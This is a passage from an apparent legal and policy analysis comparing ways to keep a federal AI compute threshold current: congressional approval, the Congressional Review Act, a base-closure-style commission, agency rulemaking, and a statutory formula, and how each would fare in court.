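The Constitution forbids letting one chamber of Congress approve or veto each update, though that would be much easier. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause. A statute allowed either chamber to cancel such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others. Members passed the resolution without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed copy to read.

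The Court held that the House had legislated because it had changed people's legal rights and overruled a decision that Congress had assigned to the Attorney General. Congress can legislate only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the President. According to Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*, Justice White feared in his dissent that appointed officials would now make fundamental policy decisions in place of elected ones. Schmitt makes the same complaint.

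Congress therefore can't authorize the Senate alone to approve a threshold, or the House alone to veto one. It can't give that power to both chambers without the President either. Soon after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed a ruling against a two-chamber veto of Federal Trade Commission rules.

An approval requirement lawfully gives each chamber much the same power as a one-house legislative veto. If the House never votes on the joint resolution to approve an update, the old threshold stays in force and nobody's legal rights change. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made this point in a lecture published in 1984.

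### Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must already send each rule to both chambers before it takes effect, and Congress can overturn it by joint resolution. The Act would apply to a threshold update under clause B. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 rules overturned so far, 23 of them in the current Congress.

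Congress can act quickly on resolutions to disapprove agency rules. In the Senate, 30 senators can force such a resolution out of committee after 20 days. Debate lasts at most ten hours, senators cannot offer amendments, and a simple majority decides. According to Schmitt, senators introduced a resolution against a rule on digital payment apps on February 27, 2025. It passed the Senate by 51 to 47 and the House by 219 to 211, and the rule had been overturned by May 9.

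However, the President has to sign the resolution, and presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules. Congress mostly uses the act after a change of president, when members get a new period to overturn the last administration's late rules. The act gives Congress little control over an update the current President supports.

Once Congress overturns a rule under the act, the agency also may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless a later law specifically allows it. Suppose Congress rejects a cut from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and a year later the efficiency index implies a threshold of 1.1 × 10^25. The agency would say that this is a new number based on new evidence, while a developer would say that it is a stricter version of the same rule. The act doesn't define "substantially the same", and the Congressional Research Service says it is uncertain whether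 courts can review the question. On a broad reading, one disapproval could block every further cut until Congress passed a law allowing it.

Under clause B, the Secretary would then have a statutory duty to revise the threshold but might be unable to do so. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes a similar case from that year, in which Congress overturned a rule on methane charges that carried out a program Congress had created three years earlier. An AI statute could prevent this by stating that the bar doesn't apply to an update based on a later year's index.

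### The base-closure model

For about a decade before 1988, the Pentagon closed no major military base, because members of Congress protected the ones in their own districts. Congress solved this by making closure the default. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission reviewed the Defense Secretary's list of bases to close, and the President accepted or rejected the whole list. If the President accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against them within 45 days. Congress never enacted one, and in 2005, the last round, the House defeated such a resolution 324 to 85.

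The politics of updating a threshold are similar to those of closing military bases, because the costs fall on a few companies. Congress could have a commission recommend a number each year and let it take effect unless Congress objected. But a single number wouldn't give members the same political cover as a long list of bases, which a member could vote for knowing that many other districts were also losing something.

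A threshold adopted by the President would avoid the arbitrary-and-capricious review that applies to agency rules. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard could not sue under the APA, because the President made the final decision and is not an agency. But Congress would not have enacted the threshold, so developers could still argue that the President had exceeded the statute, as the challengers to the tariffs did successfully.

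Congress tried a simpler version of this approach for computers. A 1997 law required the President to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before raising the computing speed that triggered certain export checks. Computers improved so quickly that Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

| Design | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop an update the President supports | Legal status of the number |
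| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval required | The old threshold stays | One chamber fails to pass it | Equivalent to a statute, if Congress words its approval that way |
| Disapproval allowed | The update stands | Usually two-thirds of both chambers, to override a veto | Agency rule |
| Base-closure model | The update takes effect | Usually two-thirds of both chambers, to override a veto | Presidential decision under delegated power |

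Schmitt would have good reason to reject the base-closure model. Congress could vote on an update, but a majority that opposed it would usually still lose. The REINS Act is closer to his aims, but it mainly covers rules with an annual economic effect above $100 million. It would probably not cover most threshold updates, so an AI law would need its own approval clause.

### Which fast-track rules can bind a chamber

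Supporters of an approval requirement could reduce the risk of inaction by adding a fast-track procedure. These procedures usually include a committee deadline, a right for any member to call up the resolution, a limit on debate and a ban on amendments. The limit on debate matters most in the Senate, because it removes the need for 60 votes to end debate.

None of these devices can bind either chamber, because the Constitution lets each set its own rules. Either chamber can change or suspend a fast track without the other's consent, even if the fast track is in a statute. The Congressional Review Act expressly acknowledges this power.

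In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia. In March 2025 its leaders wanted to avoid a vote on ending the emergency behind some of President Trump's tariffs. The law gave a committee 15 calendar days to act, so the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days.

A fast track is still useful because members have to vote openly to disable it, but only the default outcome is binding. If the statute provides that a new threshold takes effect on July 1 unless Congress enacts a different one, neither chamber can stop it by changing how it counts days.

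### Numbers that Congress has to change itself

The federal minimum wage is the best-known warning about relying on Congress for updates. Congress last raised it in a 2007 law, which brought it to $7.25 an hour in its final step in July 2009. By late 2025 prices had risen by about half, so the wage had lost about a third of its value. In 2019 the House passed a bill to raise it to $15 in stages, but the Senate never voted on it.

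Defenders of congressional control can reply that many members oppose raising the minimum wage, rather than neglecting it. These members think it should be lower or shouldn't exist, and they are entitled to block an increase. That is fair, and it applies to AI too, since some members would be glad to see a threshold go out of date. But an approval requirement lets them weaken the law without voting to weaken it, which isn't the accountability Schmitt wants. About 30 states have responded to federal inaction by setting higher minimum wages. States could do the same for AI only if Congress left their laws in force.

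Deposit insurance is a more worrying example, because few politicians oppose it. Congress left the limit for ordinary bank accounts at $100,000 from 1980 until October 2008, then raised it to $250,000 less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Congress can evidently change a number quickly in a crisis, but a threshold meant to prevent a disaster should be updated beforehand.

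Congress has often chosen not to approve each update itself. For example, it indexed merger thresholds and civil penalties so that it wouldn't have to keep revising them. Schmitt concedes that Congress "has sat on its hands" since *Loper Bright* and that reforms needing 60 Senate votes may not pass.

A compute threshold goes out of date faster than any of these numbers. The minimum wage took 16 years to lose a third of its value, but if efficiency triples annually, a compute threshold is three times too high after one year.

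### California's recommendations

California chose a weaker form of this design in SB 53. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the legislature decides whether to change them. The department took public input until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

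*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that this advisory role replaced the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The department can recommend criteria other than computation, such as capabilities. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this.

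The department's instructions could support either lowering or raising the threshold. The committee's analysis cites improvements in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. But under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the definition should cover models "at the frontier" of AI development. As with clause A, that wording could justify raising the threshold.

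California's statute also directs the department to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress set the threshold at 10^26 operations and then failed to update it, California's recommendations might remain at that number too.

California's legislature can act on advice more easily than Congress because it has no filibuster and can pass an ordinary bill by majority vote. Even so, the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

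*Loper Bright* gave California no legal reason to take the power away from the Attorney General, because it interprets the federal APA and state courts follow their own rules when they read state statutes. In *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the California Supreme Court said that courts should review a regulation narrowly if the legislature delegated the power to make it. An Attorney General with express authority to update the threshold would have been in a strong position to defend those updates in court.

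## Whether each route keeps the threshold current

A compute threshold that survives legal challenges can still be useless if nobody updates it. The procedure may take too long, or the officials in charge may not want to act. A statutory formula best addresses both problems, provided Congress also specifies what happens if the Secretary of Commerce publishes nothing.

### How long agencies take

Estimates of how long federal rulemaking takes differ by years, partly because researchers studied different kinds of rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, to final publication. This figure excludes litigation. Six of the rules studied, or 1.7 percent, took more than ten years.

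*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives a much higher figure. The 16 rules it studied took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The GAO chose major or otherwise significant rules, mostly about health, safety and the environment, and warned that the sample wasn't representative. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) also gives an average of more than four years for rules that began with an advance notice, an optional early request for information. It's unclear whether that step causes delay or agencies just use it for difficult rules.

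A threshold update should be faster than most of these, because the agency can reuse its method and the comments will mostly concern one number. Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies took effect less than 17 months after President Biden's order of August 2023, even with an advance notice. A year is therefore a fair but slightly optimistic assumption for the rulemaking itself, if the agency wants to finish.

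Agencies rarely skip advance comment on major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and found that agencies had issued 128 of them as interim or direct final rules without first publishing a proposal. Of those, 55 responded to COVID-19. An agency can skip the comment period when a statute sets the formula, as it does for civil penalties, but usually not when the Secretary chooses the threshold.

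### How long Congress takes

Congress can act faster than an agency or much more slowly. It used the Congressional Review Act's fast-track procedure to overturn the rule on digital payment apps about ten weeks after senators introduced the resolution.

The law on outbound investment is a better guide to ordinary legislation. Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn introduced an early version in May 2021. The Senate voted 91 to 6 for a narrower version in July 2023, but negotiators left it out of that year's final defense bill. Congress enacted the COINS Act in December 2025, four and a half years after the first bill. The text changed a great deal over that period, and a bill that replaced one number would be simpler, but it would also have fewer legislators pushing for it. Even with overwhelming Senate support, outbound investment controls took more than two years to become law.

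### How far behind each design falls

Suppose Congress keeps the FRONTIER Act's two-year review cycle but lets the agency lower the threshold as well as raise it. The agency measures efficiency on January 1, 2027, spends a year on the rulemaking and then waits 180 days. The new threshold takes effect around July 1, 2028, when the data behind it are 18 months old. If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the threshold is too high by a factor of

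error = annual efficiency gain ^ years since measurement

With threefold annual gains, a threshold based on data from January 2027 is 3^1.5, or about 5, times too high when it takes effect in July 2028. The next update uses data from January 2029 and takes effect in July 2030. Just before then, the old threshold's data are three and a half years old, and it is 3^3.5, or about 47, times too high. If the 2027 data implied a threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 operations, the correct threshold would be 6.4 × 10^24 in July 2028 and 7.1 × 10^23 in July 2030.

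The annual formula keeps the threshold much more current. Under the sample version of clause C, the Secretary publishes the threshold by January 31 and it takes effect 90 days later. If the index measures efficiency at the end of December, the data are four months old on the effective date and 16 months old just before the next update. The threshold is 1.4 times the correct level at first and 4.3 times the correct level at the end. If the index averages the whole year instead, the data are effectively about six months older, and those multiples rise to about 2.5 and 7.5. The statute should therefore specify the measurement date.

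For approval by Congress, assume again that an agency makes a proposal every two years, after a year of preparation, and that the new number takes effect as soon as it becomes law. If Congress always approves within ten weeks, the threshold is 3.7 times too high when it takes effect and about 33 times too high just before the next update. If approval takes as long as the outbound investment law did, the threshold is already about 420 times too high when it takes effect.

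The table shows how many times too high each threshold would be just before its next update.

| Design | Age of the data by then | 2× annual gain | 3× annual gain | 6× annual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rulemaking every two years | 3.5 years | 11 | 47 | 530 |
| Rulemaking every year | 2.5 years | 5.7 | 16 | 88 |
| Annual formula, before any cap | 1.3 years | 2.5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Congress approves within ten weeks, every two years | 3.2 years | 9.2 | 33 | 310 |

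If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the sample formula's cap would make the error double with every update, because the threshold could fall only to a third of its previous value.

Faster algorithmic progress would make the threshold most outdated under the slow designs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compared individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computation. The median reduction in computation was about tenfold a year, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable. At that rate, two-year rulemaking would leave the threshold about 3,200 times too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI could speed up algorithmic progress by automating the research.

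Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If a similar breakthrough came the day after a measurement, the annual formula would take 16 months to start reflecting it, and two-year rulemaking would take three and a half years.

An agency can reduce the delay without changing the procedure. It could forecast efficiency for the date the rule takes effect, or put a schedule of reductions in a single rule, such as halving the threshold every year until the next review. It could also put its own formula in a regulation, much as the FCC updates its telephone charge each quarter without a new rulemaking. The forecasts might be wrong, but relying on old data amounts to forecasting that progress has stopped. A willing agency with a broad enough statute could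 therefore keep the threshold nearly as current as a statutory formula would.

### What became of Executive Order 14110

The federal government has already tried requiring an agency to update an AI threshold. In an order of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for a reporting requirement (quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*). Until Commerce defined those conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

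Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. On September 11, more than ten months after the order, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) and allowed a month for comments. The rule would have required companies to notify Commerce each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policies, as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

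Commerce's proposal kept the main threshold but adjusted other conditions. It had no separate figure for biological data, and in its definition of a large computing cluster, it raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce also said it expected to update the conditions as technology advanced.

It had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported the revocation to Congress that March. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order.

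Trump could revoke the order without taking comments or giving reasons that would satisfy a court, because the President is not an agency under the APA. Nobody could realistically have sued Commerce for abandoning the updates either. Its duty to make them came from the order, which, like most executive orders, stated that it created no enforceable rights. The proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry "in his discretion". After the revocation, the government could still require reports, but Commerce no longer had to.

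Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI repeats some of the 2023 order's tasks but relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Any President can revoke the 2026 order too. Only Congress could repeal a statutory duty to update the threshold, though an administration could still ignore it.

### Ordering an agency to act

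Section 706(1) of the APA requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court interpreted this narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (*SUWA*, 2004). Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The statute required the bureau to manage the land without impairing its suitability for that protection.

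The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Scalia wrote that a plaintiff must identify a "discrete" action that the law requires the agency to take. The statute in *SUWA* set a mandatory goal but left the bureau to decide how to achieve it, and the Court did not want judges supervising an agency's daily work. Scalia added that if a law requires a decision by a deadline but leaves the substance of that decision to the agency, a court can order the agency to decide but can't tell it what to decide.

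The wording of an update clause therefore matters a great deal:

| Words in the statute | What a court could order |
| --- | --- |
| "may revise the threshold" | No revision |
| "shall keep the threshold current" | Probably nothing, because this is a goal and not a discrete action |
| "shall review the threshold every two years and publish the reasons" | A review and published reasons, but no change |
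| "shall set a revised threshold by January 31" | A decision, but not a particular number |
| "shall publish the result of this formula by January 31" | Publication of the number the formula gives |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines the first and third of these. If the official skipped a review, a court could order one, but the official could then conclude that no increase was warranted.

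Even if the statute says only that the agency "may" update the threshold, a company or advocacy group can petition the agency to start a rulemaking and challenge a refusal in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to base its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars on reasons that the statute allowed. But the Court called review of such refusals extremely limited, so an agency that said it was waiting for researchers to agree on how to measure efficiency would probably win.

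### Proving that a delay is unreasonable

If the statute has no deadline, a plaintiff must show that the agency has taken unreasonably long. Courts use a test from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. The plaintiffs in that case wanted the FCC to decide whether AT&T had overcharged its customers, a question the commission had left open for years. The appeals court in Washington listed six factors:

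1. The agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable in the statute can help define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when it affects human health and welfare than when it affects only economic interests.
4. The court should consider whether an order would take resources from more important work.
5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
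6. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agency acted in bad faith.

The court in *TRAC* didn't order an immediate decision. It kept control of the case and made the FCC report on its progress.

Someone seeking a lower compute threshold could make a decent argument under the third factor, because the threshold exists to prevent disasters, and could point to any review cycle under the second. The agency would reply that its few AI specialists were busy with more urgent work. Judges take this argument seriously even when Congress has set a deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on a generic drug, but the D.C. Circuit refused to intervene because an order would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. The Tenth Circuit is stricter, and held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) that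 a court must order action once an agency misses a firm statutory deadline.

Even a successful lawsuit can be a slow way to update a threshold. In 2009 advocacy groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency to lower its limit for lead in floor dust from 40 micrograms per square foot. The agency agreed to start a rulemaking but hadn't proposed a new limit eight years later. In *A Community Voice v. EPA* (2017), the Ninth Circuit applied the *TRAC* factors and ordered a proposal within 90 days and a final rule a year after that. The agency lowered the limit to 10 in 2019. A delay like this is a bigger problem for a compute threshold because the threshold becomes less accurate as the lawsuit continues, while the toxicity of lead stays the same.

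Plaintiffs in the lead case could also show that the old limit endangered particular children. People who want a lower compute threshold usually can't show a comparable injury, so lawsuits to compel updates may do more to raise thresholds than to lower them. Congress can help a little by requiring the Secretary to publish the index and the reasons for each decision. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a statute required a political organization to disclose. A similar plaintiff might be able to force publication of the efficiency data, but not a lower threshold.

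### Explaining a reversal

An unwilling administration might also try to undo an update that its predecessor finished. The leading case on such reversals is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could violate its indecency rules. The Supreme Court upheld the change five to four, holding that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

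A new Secretary who wanted to restore a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore do better to accept the previous Secretary's finding on efficiency and cite the burden on small developers, if the statute allows that.

But a Secretary who wants a weaker threshold can get one more easily by not updating it. If efficiency triples annually, two years without an update weaken the threshold by a factor of nine, and the Secretary has no change of position to explain.

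### An administration that doesn't want to update

The Trump administration has strongly favored deregulation. Its *Regulatory Reform Report* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones in the 2025 fiscal year, which it presents as a ratio of 129 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference, since only 218 of the deregulatory actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations. Counting only those, the ratio is still more than 43 to 1. An official in such an administration would be unlikely to lower a threshold voluntarily.

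Requiring Congress to approve changes protects an existing threshold well, because no official can raise it, but it's the worst design for getting a new one. If the statute says the Secretary "may" propose an update, the Secretary can decline. If Congress acts without a proposal, the President can veto the bill, and no court can order Congress to vote. A board that the President can dismiss isn't much better, though an index body in the legislative branch could keep publishing figures and make the failure to update obvious.

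Rulemaking with a mandatory deadline is somewhat stronger, because a successful lawsuit forces the Secretary to decide. But a reluctant Secretary could still choose the lowest credible estimate of progress and the largest allowance for small developers, and a court would probably defer to both choices.

The formula holds up best because the Secretary has the least to decide. Publishing a calculated number by January 31 is the sort of discrete duty that *SUWA* allows courts to enforce. Still, the sample version has a gap. It tells the Secretary to assume that efficiency doubled if the index "cannot" be calculated, but not what happens if the Secretary simply doesn't publish. The previous threshold would then stay in force until someone with standing won a lawsuit. Congress could close the gap with one more sentence:

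> "If the Secretary has not published a threshold by January 31, the threshold falls to one-half of its previous level on May 1."

The threshold would change without any action by the executive branch, and developers could calculate the new number themselves. If efficiency tripled annually and the Secretary published nothing for four years, the error would grow by a factor of about 5, compared with 81 if the threshold stayed fixed. A hostile Secretary could still publish on time and understate progress, which is a good reason for an outside body to publish its own measurement too.

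No design can make an administration enforce the law. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, when GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce still didn't enforce the rule, and on November 19, 2026, it formally removed most of it, including the restriction on model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

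Courts seldom intervene in such cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. It left open whether they could review a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's statutory duties.

Keeping the threshold current has some value even when nobody is enforcing it. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a developer that ignored its duties under one President could face a fine under the next. This is possible only if the threshold covered the developer at the time, because a later administration can't lower it retroactively to punish past conduct.

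## One lowered threshold tested in court under each design

Even a timely update can be struck down in court. Suppose a statute sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish a safety framework before they release a model above it. The efficiency index is later measured at 3.3, and the official threshold falls to 3 × 10^25. A developer has just trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations but hasn't released it. It expects the framework to cost $1 million, so it sues.

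Who set the threshold depends on the design. It could be an independent board whose members the President may dismiss only for cause, the Secretary of Commerce acting under clause B after public comment, or the Secretary applying the statutory formula in clause C. In the design that requires Congress's approval, the Secretary only proposed the threshold and Congress wrote it into the statute.

An index of exactly 2 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, so the developer's model ought to be exempt only if efficiency has no more than doubled. If the true index is 2.8 rather than 3.3, the government has made a mistake, but a correct threshold would still cover the model. The developer may win anyway, because a court that finds a serious flaw in a rule usually cancels the number instead of correcting it, which restores the old threshold of 10^26.

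### Standing and timing

The $1 million bill is enough of an injury to give the developer standing. The Supreme Court said in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that there is ordinarily little question about standing when the government regulates the plaintiff directly.

Other companies may be able to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge EPA's approval of California's car emission rules because those rules would reduce gasoline sales. A cloud company might similarly argue that a lower threshold leads its customers to train smaller models and buy less computing time, though it would need evidence that they do.

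The developer can sue before it is fined, but only after a final agency action. Neither a research institute's index reading nor a proposal to Congress counts as one. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Court refused to review the Commerce Secretary's census report under the APA because the President could still change the figures. If Congress enacts the number, the developer has to sue the officials who would enforce the law, because it can't sue Congress. The developer can almost certainly get into court under all four designs.

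### Corner Post and the six-year clock

Suits against the federal government normally must be filed within six years. Several appeals courts counted the six years from the date an agency issued its rule, until the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024).

Corner Post is a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota that opened in 2018. In 2021 it challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees, as Jenner & Block's *Opening the Floodgates* recounts. The appeals court held that the six-year deadline to sue had passed, which by its reasoning happened before the store opened. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that the six years start when the rule first injures the plaintiff, because nobody can bring an APA claim before being injured.

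The dissenters warned that this would "devastate the functioning of the Federal Government". Hogan Lovells points out that companies challenge most major rules immediately anyway. But agencies have some reason to worry, because they can win in one court and lose the same argument in another more than a decade later. In this case, the D.C. Circuit upheld the fee rule in 2014, but a federal judge in North Dakota struck it down in August 2025. The judge left the rule in force during the appeal.

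A startup founded in 2035 could use *Corner Post* to challenge a threshold from 2028, but it usually wouldn't need to. A threshold that no longer applies rarely harms anyone, and each update is a new final action that opens a new period for suing over the current threshold.

The method stays in effect longer than any one year's number. Suppose the Secretary adopts a method by regulation in 2028 and uses it to set the number every January. A company covered by the law since 2028 has until 2034 to challenge the method directly, and setting the 2035 number doesn't by itself restart that period. The period does restart if the Secretary reconsiders the method and decides to keep it, because courts treat that as a new decision. Agencies often try to avoid this by announcing that they aren't reopening the older parts of a rule.

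A company that misses the deadline may still be able to challenge the method when the agency enforces it. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a footnote in *Corner Post* noting that the Federal Reserve itself left this possibility open. Congress can prevent most of these disputes by putting the method in the statute, as clause C does.

### The claim that the agency lacked power

After *Loper Bright*, the judge decides independently how far the Secretary's power extends. Clause B expressly lets the Secretary set another number, so the developer can dispute only the limits of that power. The developer might show that its model scores below the best models that 10^26 operations could produce in 2026, and argue that the clause was meant to cover only models "at least as capable". The Secretary would answer that the clause requires one number for all models, and that any number will cover some weak ones.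 The Secretary should win, and so should an independent board if its statute used the same words. If the statute allowed only increases, as the FRONTIER Act does, the developer would almost certainly win against either.

The developer could also object that it trained its model before the threshold was lowered. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't make retroactive rules unless Congress clearly allows it. But the duty here applies when a developer releases a model, and this developer hasn't released its model yet. The argument would be much stronger if the Secretary tried to fine a company for a release that was lawful at the time. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, avoids the issue by applying each new threshold only to obligations that arise after that threshold takes effect.

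Under the formula, the court mostly checks arithmetic. The sample version of clause C bars the threshold from falling below a third of the previous year's number. From 10^26, the lowest lawful figure is about 3.3 × 10^25, so a notice announcing 3 × 10^25 would set the threshold too low. The developer would be right about the law but gain nothing, because the corrected number would still cover its model. If Congress enacted the number itself, the developer could not claim that an agency had set it unlawfully.

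### Wrong procedure

Suppose the Secretary proposed 4 × 10^25, received a new index reading after the comment period closed, and adopted 3 × 10^25 without asking for more comments. The developer knew the proposal would cover its model, so the change in the number didn't surprise it. Its better complaint is that it had no chance to criticize the new reading.

Under the APA, courts must consider whether an error was harmful, and the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) that the challenger normally has to show that it was. The developer should therefore explain what it would have told the Secretary. It would have a decent case if, for example, the new reading relied on a benchmark whose answers had leaked into models' training data. The Secretary can avoid the risk by reopening comments for a few weeks.

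A board has the same obligations, but its update could also be struck down because the board lacked a quorum. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board couldn't act with only two of its five seats filled. The two members had already issued almost 600 decisions. A threshold board with a quorum rule could lose an update in the same way if a President had fired too many of its members to leave a quorum and the rest had issued the update anyway.

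Under the formula, the result depends on whether Congress exempted the yearly notice from public comment. The sample clause does so expressly, but the simple clause C doesn't, so the Secretary would have to persuade the court that comments on a calculation were unnecessary, and would probably succeed. Approval by Congress is the safest design in court. Since *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), courts have accepted a bill signed by the leaders of both chambers as proof that Congress passed it, and they won't examine how the chambers handled it.

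### Poor reasoning or data

This is the developer's best claim against the Secretary or a board. Courts defer heavily to technical predictions under arbitrary-and-capricious review, so the developer should look for an objection the agency never answered rather than argue that 2.8 is a better estimate than 3.3. For example, if the final rule ignored the developer's evidence that smaller training runs gain less from new algorithms, a court could well set the rule aside. The developer wouldn't have to prove that the index was below 2, because the court would be judging the agency's explanation.

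The lowered threshold would probably survive under the formula. Even if Congress chose a poor method, the Secretary has no power to use a better one, so the developer can only argue that the Secretary applied the method incorrectly. A court that agreed would most likely order a new calculation, which would help the developer only if the index came out at 2 or less.

Congress doesn't have to give reasons, so the claim has almost no chance against a number it enacted.

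The outcome of this claim is harder to predict than the others because it depends so much on the quality of the agency's record. The Secretary would probably win with a careful record but could easily lose with a careless one.

### Too much power, or too big a question

The developer would probably also claim that Congress delegated too much power. After *Consumers' Research*, clause B's instruction to hold capability constant should be enough to defeat that claim, whether the Secretary or a board applies it. The formula is safer still, unless a private institute's reading changes the threshold automatically. If Congress enacted the number itself, there is no delegation to challenge. A loss on this claim would do more damage than a loss on the earlier ones, because an agency can fix a poor explanation in a few months, but if a court strikes down the power to update, the threshold stays at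 10^26 until Congress passes another law.

A major questions challenge to a single cut of this size is weak, and would become serious only if later cuts brought ordinary businesses under the law.

### Collins and the unlawfully protected official

Only the independent board faces the last claim. After *Slaughter*, a court would almost certainly agree that the President may fire the board's members at will, but the threshold they set would not necessarily be void.

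The Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The President could remove the agency's single director only for cause. The agency had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that suffered huge losses in 2008. In 2012 it agreed to give the Treasury nearly all of the companies' net worth every quarter. Shareholders asked the courts to undo the deal because of the director's removal protection.

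The Court held that the protection was unconstitutional but that the deal was not automatically void. Everyone who had led the agency had a valid appointment and therefore the authority to act. Eight of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion. The shareholders could get relief only if the protection had harmed them. Nielson, whom the Court had appointed to defend the protection, explains that a plaintiff must show the agency would have acted differently without it (Nielson, 2021).

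The Court gave two examples of how that might happen. A President might try to fire the director and be stopped by a lower court, or might say publicly that he would fire the director if the statute allowed it. The Fifth Circuit later required evidence that the President wanted to remove the official, thought the law prevented it, and wanted the removal for reasons connected to the disputed action. In 2022, it rejected payday lenders' challenge to a consumer protection rule on this basis. When *Collins* returned to the Fifth Circuit, the shareholders lost even though they had a letter that Trump wrote after leaving office, saying that he would have fired the director.

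Other courts have been slightly more receptive to these claims. In *Michael Rop v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2022), the Sixth Circuit sent a similar case back to the trial court to decide whether the protection had harmed shareholders. *Illegitimacy Here and Now*, an article in the George Mason Law Review, argues that lower courts read too much into *Collins* and demand evidence that will almost never exist.

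*Slaughter* makes that evidence even harder to find. Presidents now know that the protection is probably unenforceable, so if a President leaves the board alone, the developer can't easily say the statute is the reason. The developer's best hope is that the President fires a member who supports the lower threshold, a trial court reinstates the member because it thinks the board resembles the Federal Reserve, and the member then casts the deciding vote. That sequence would be unusual, but it is very close to the Supreme Court's own example, and the developer should win if it happens.

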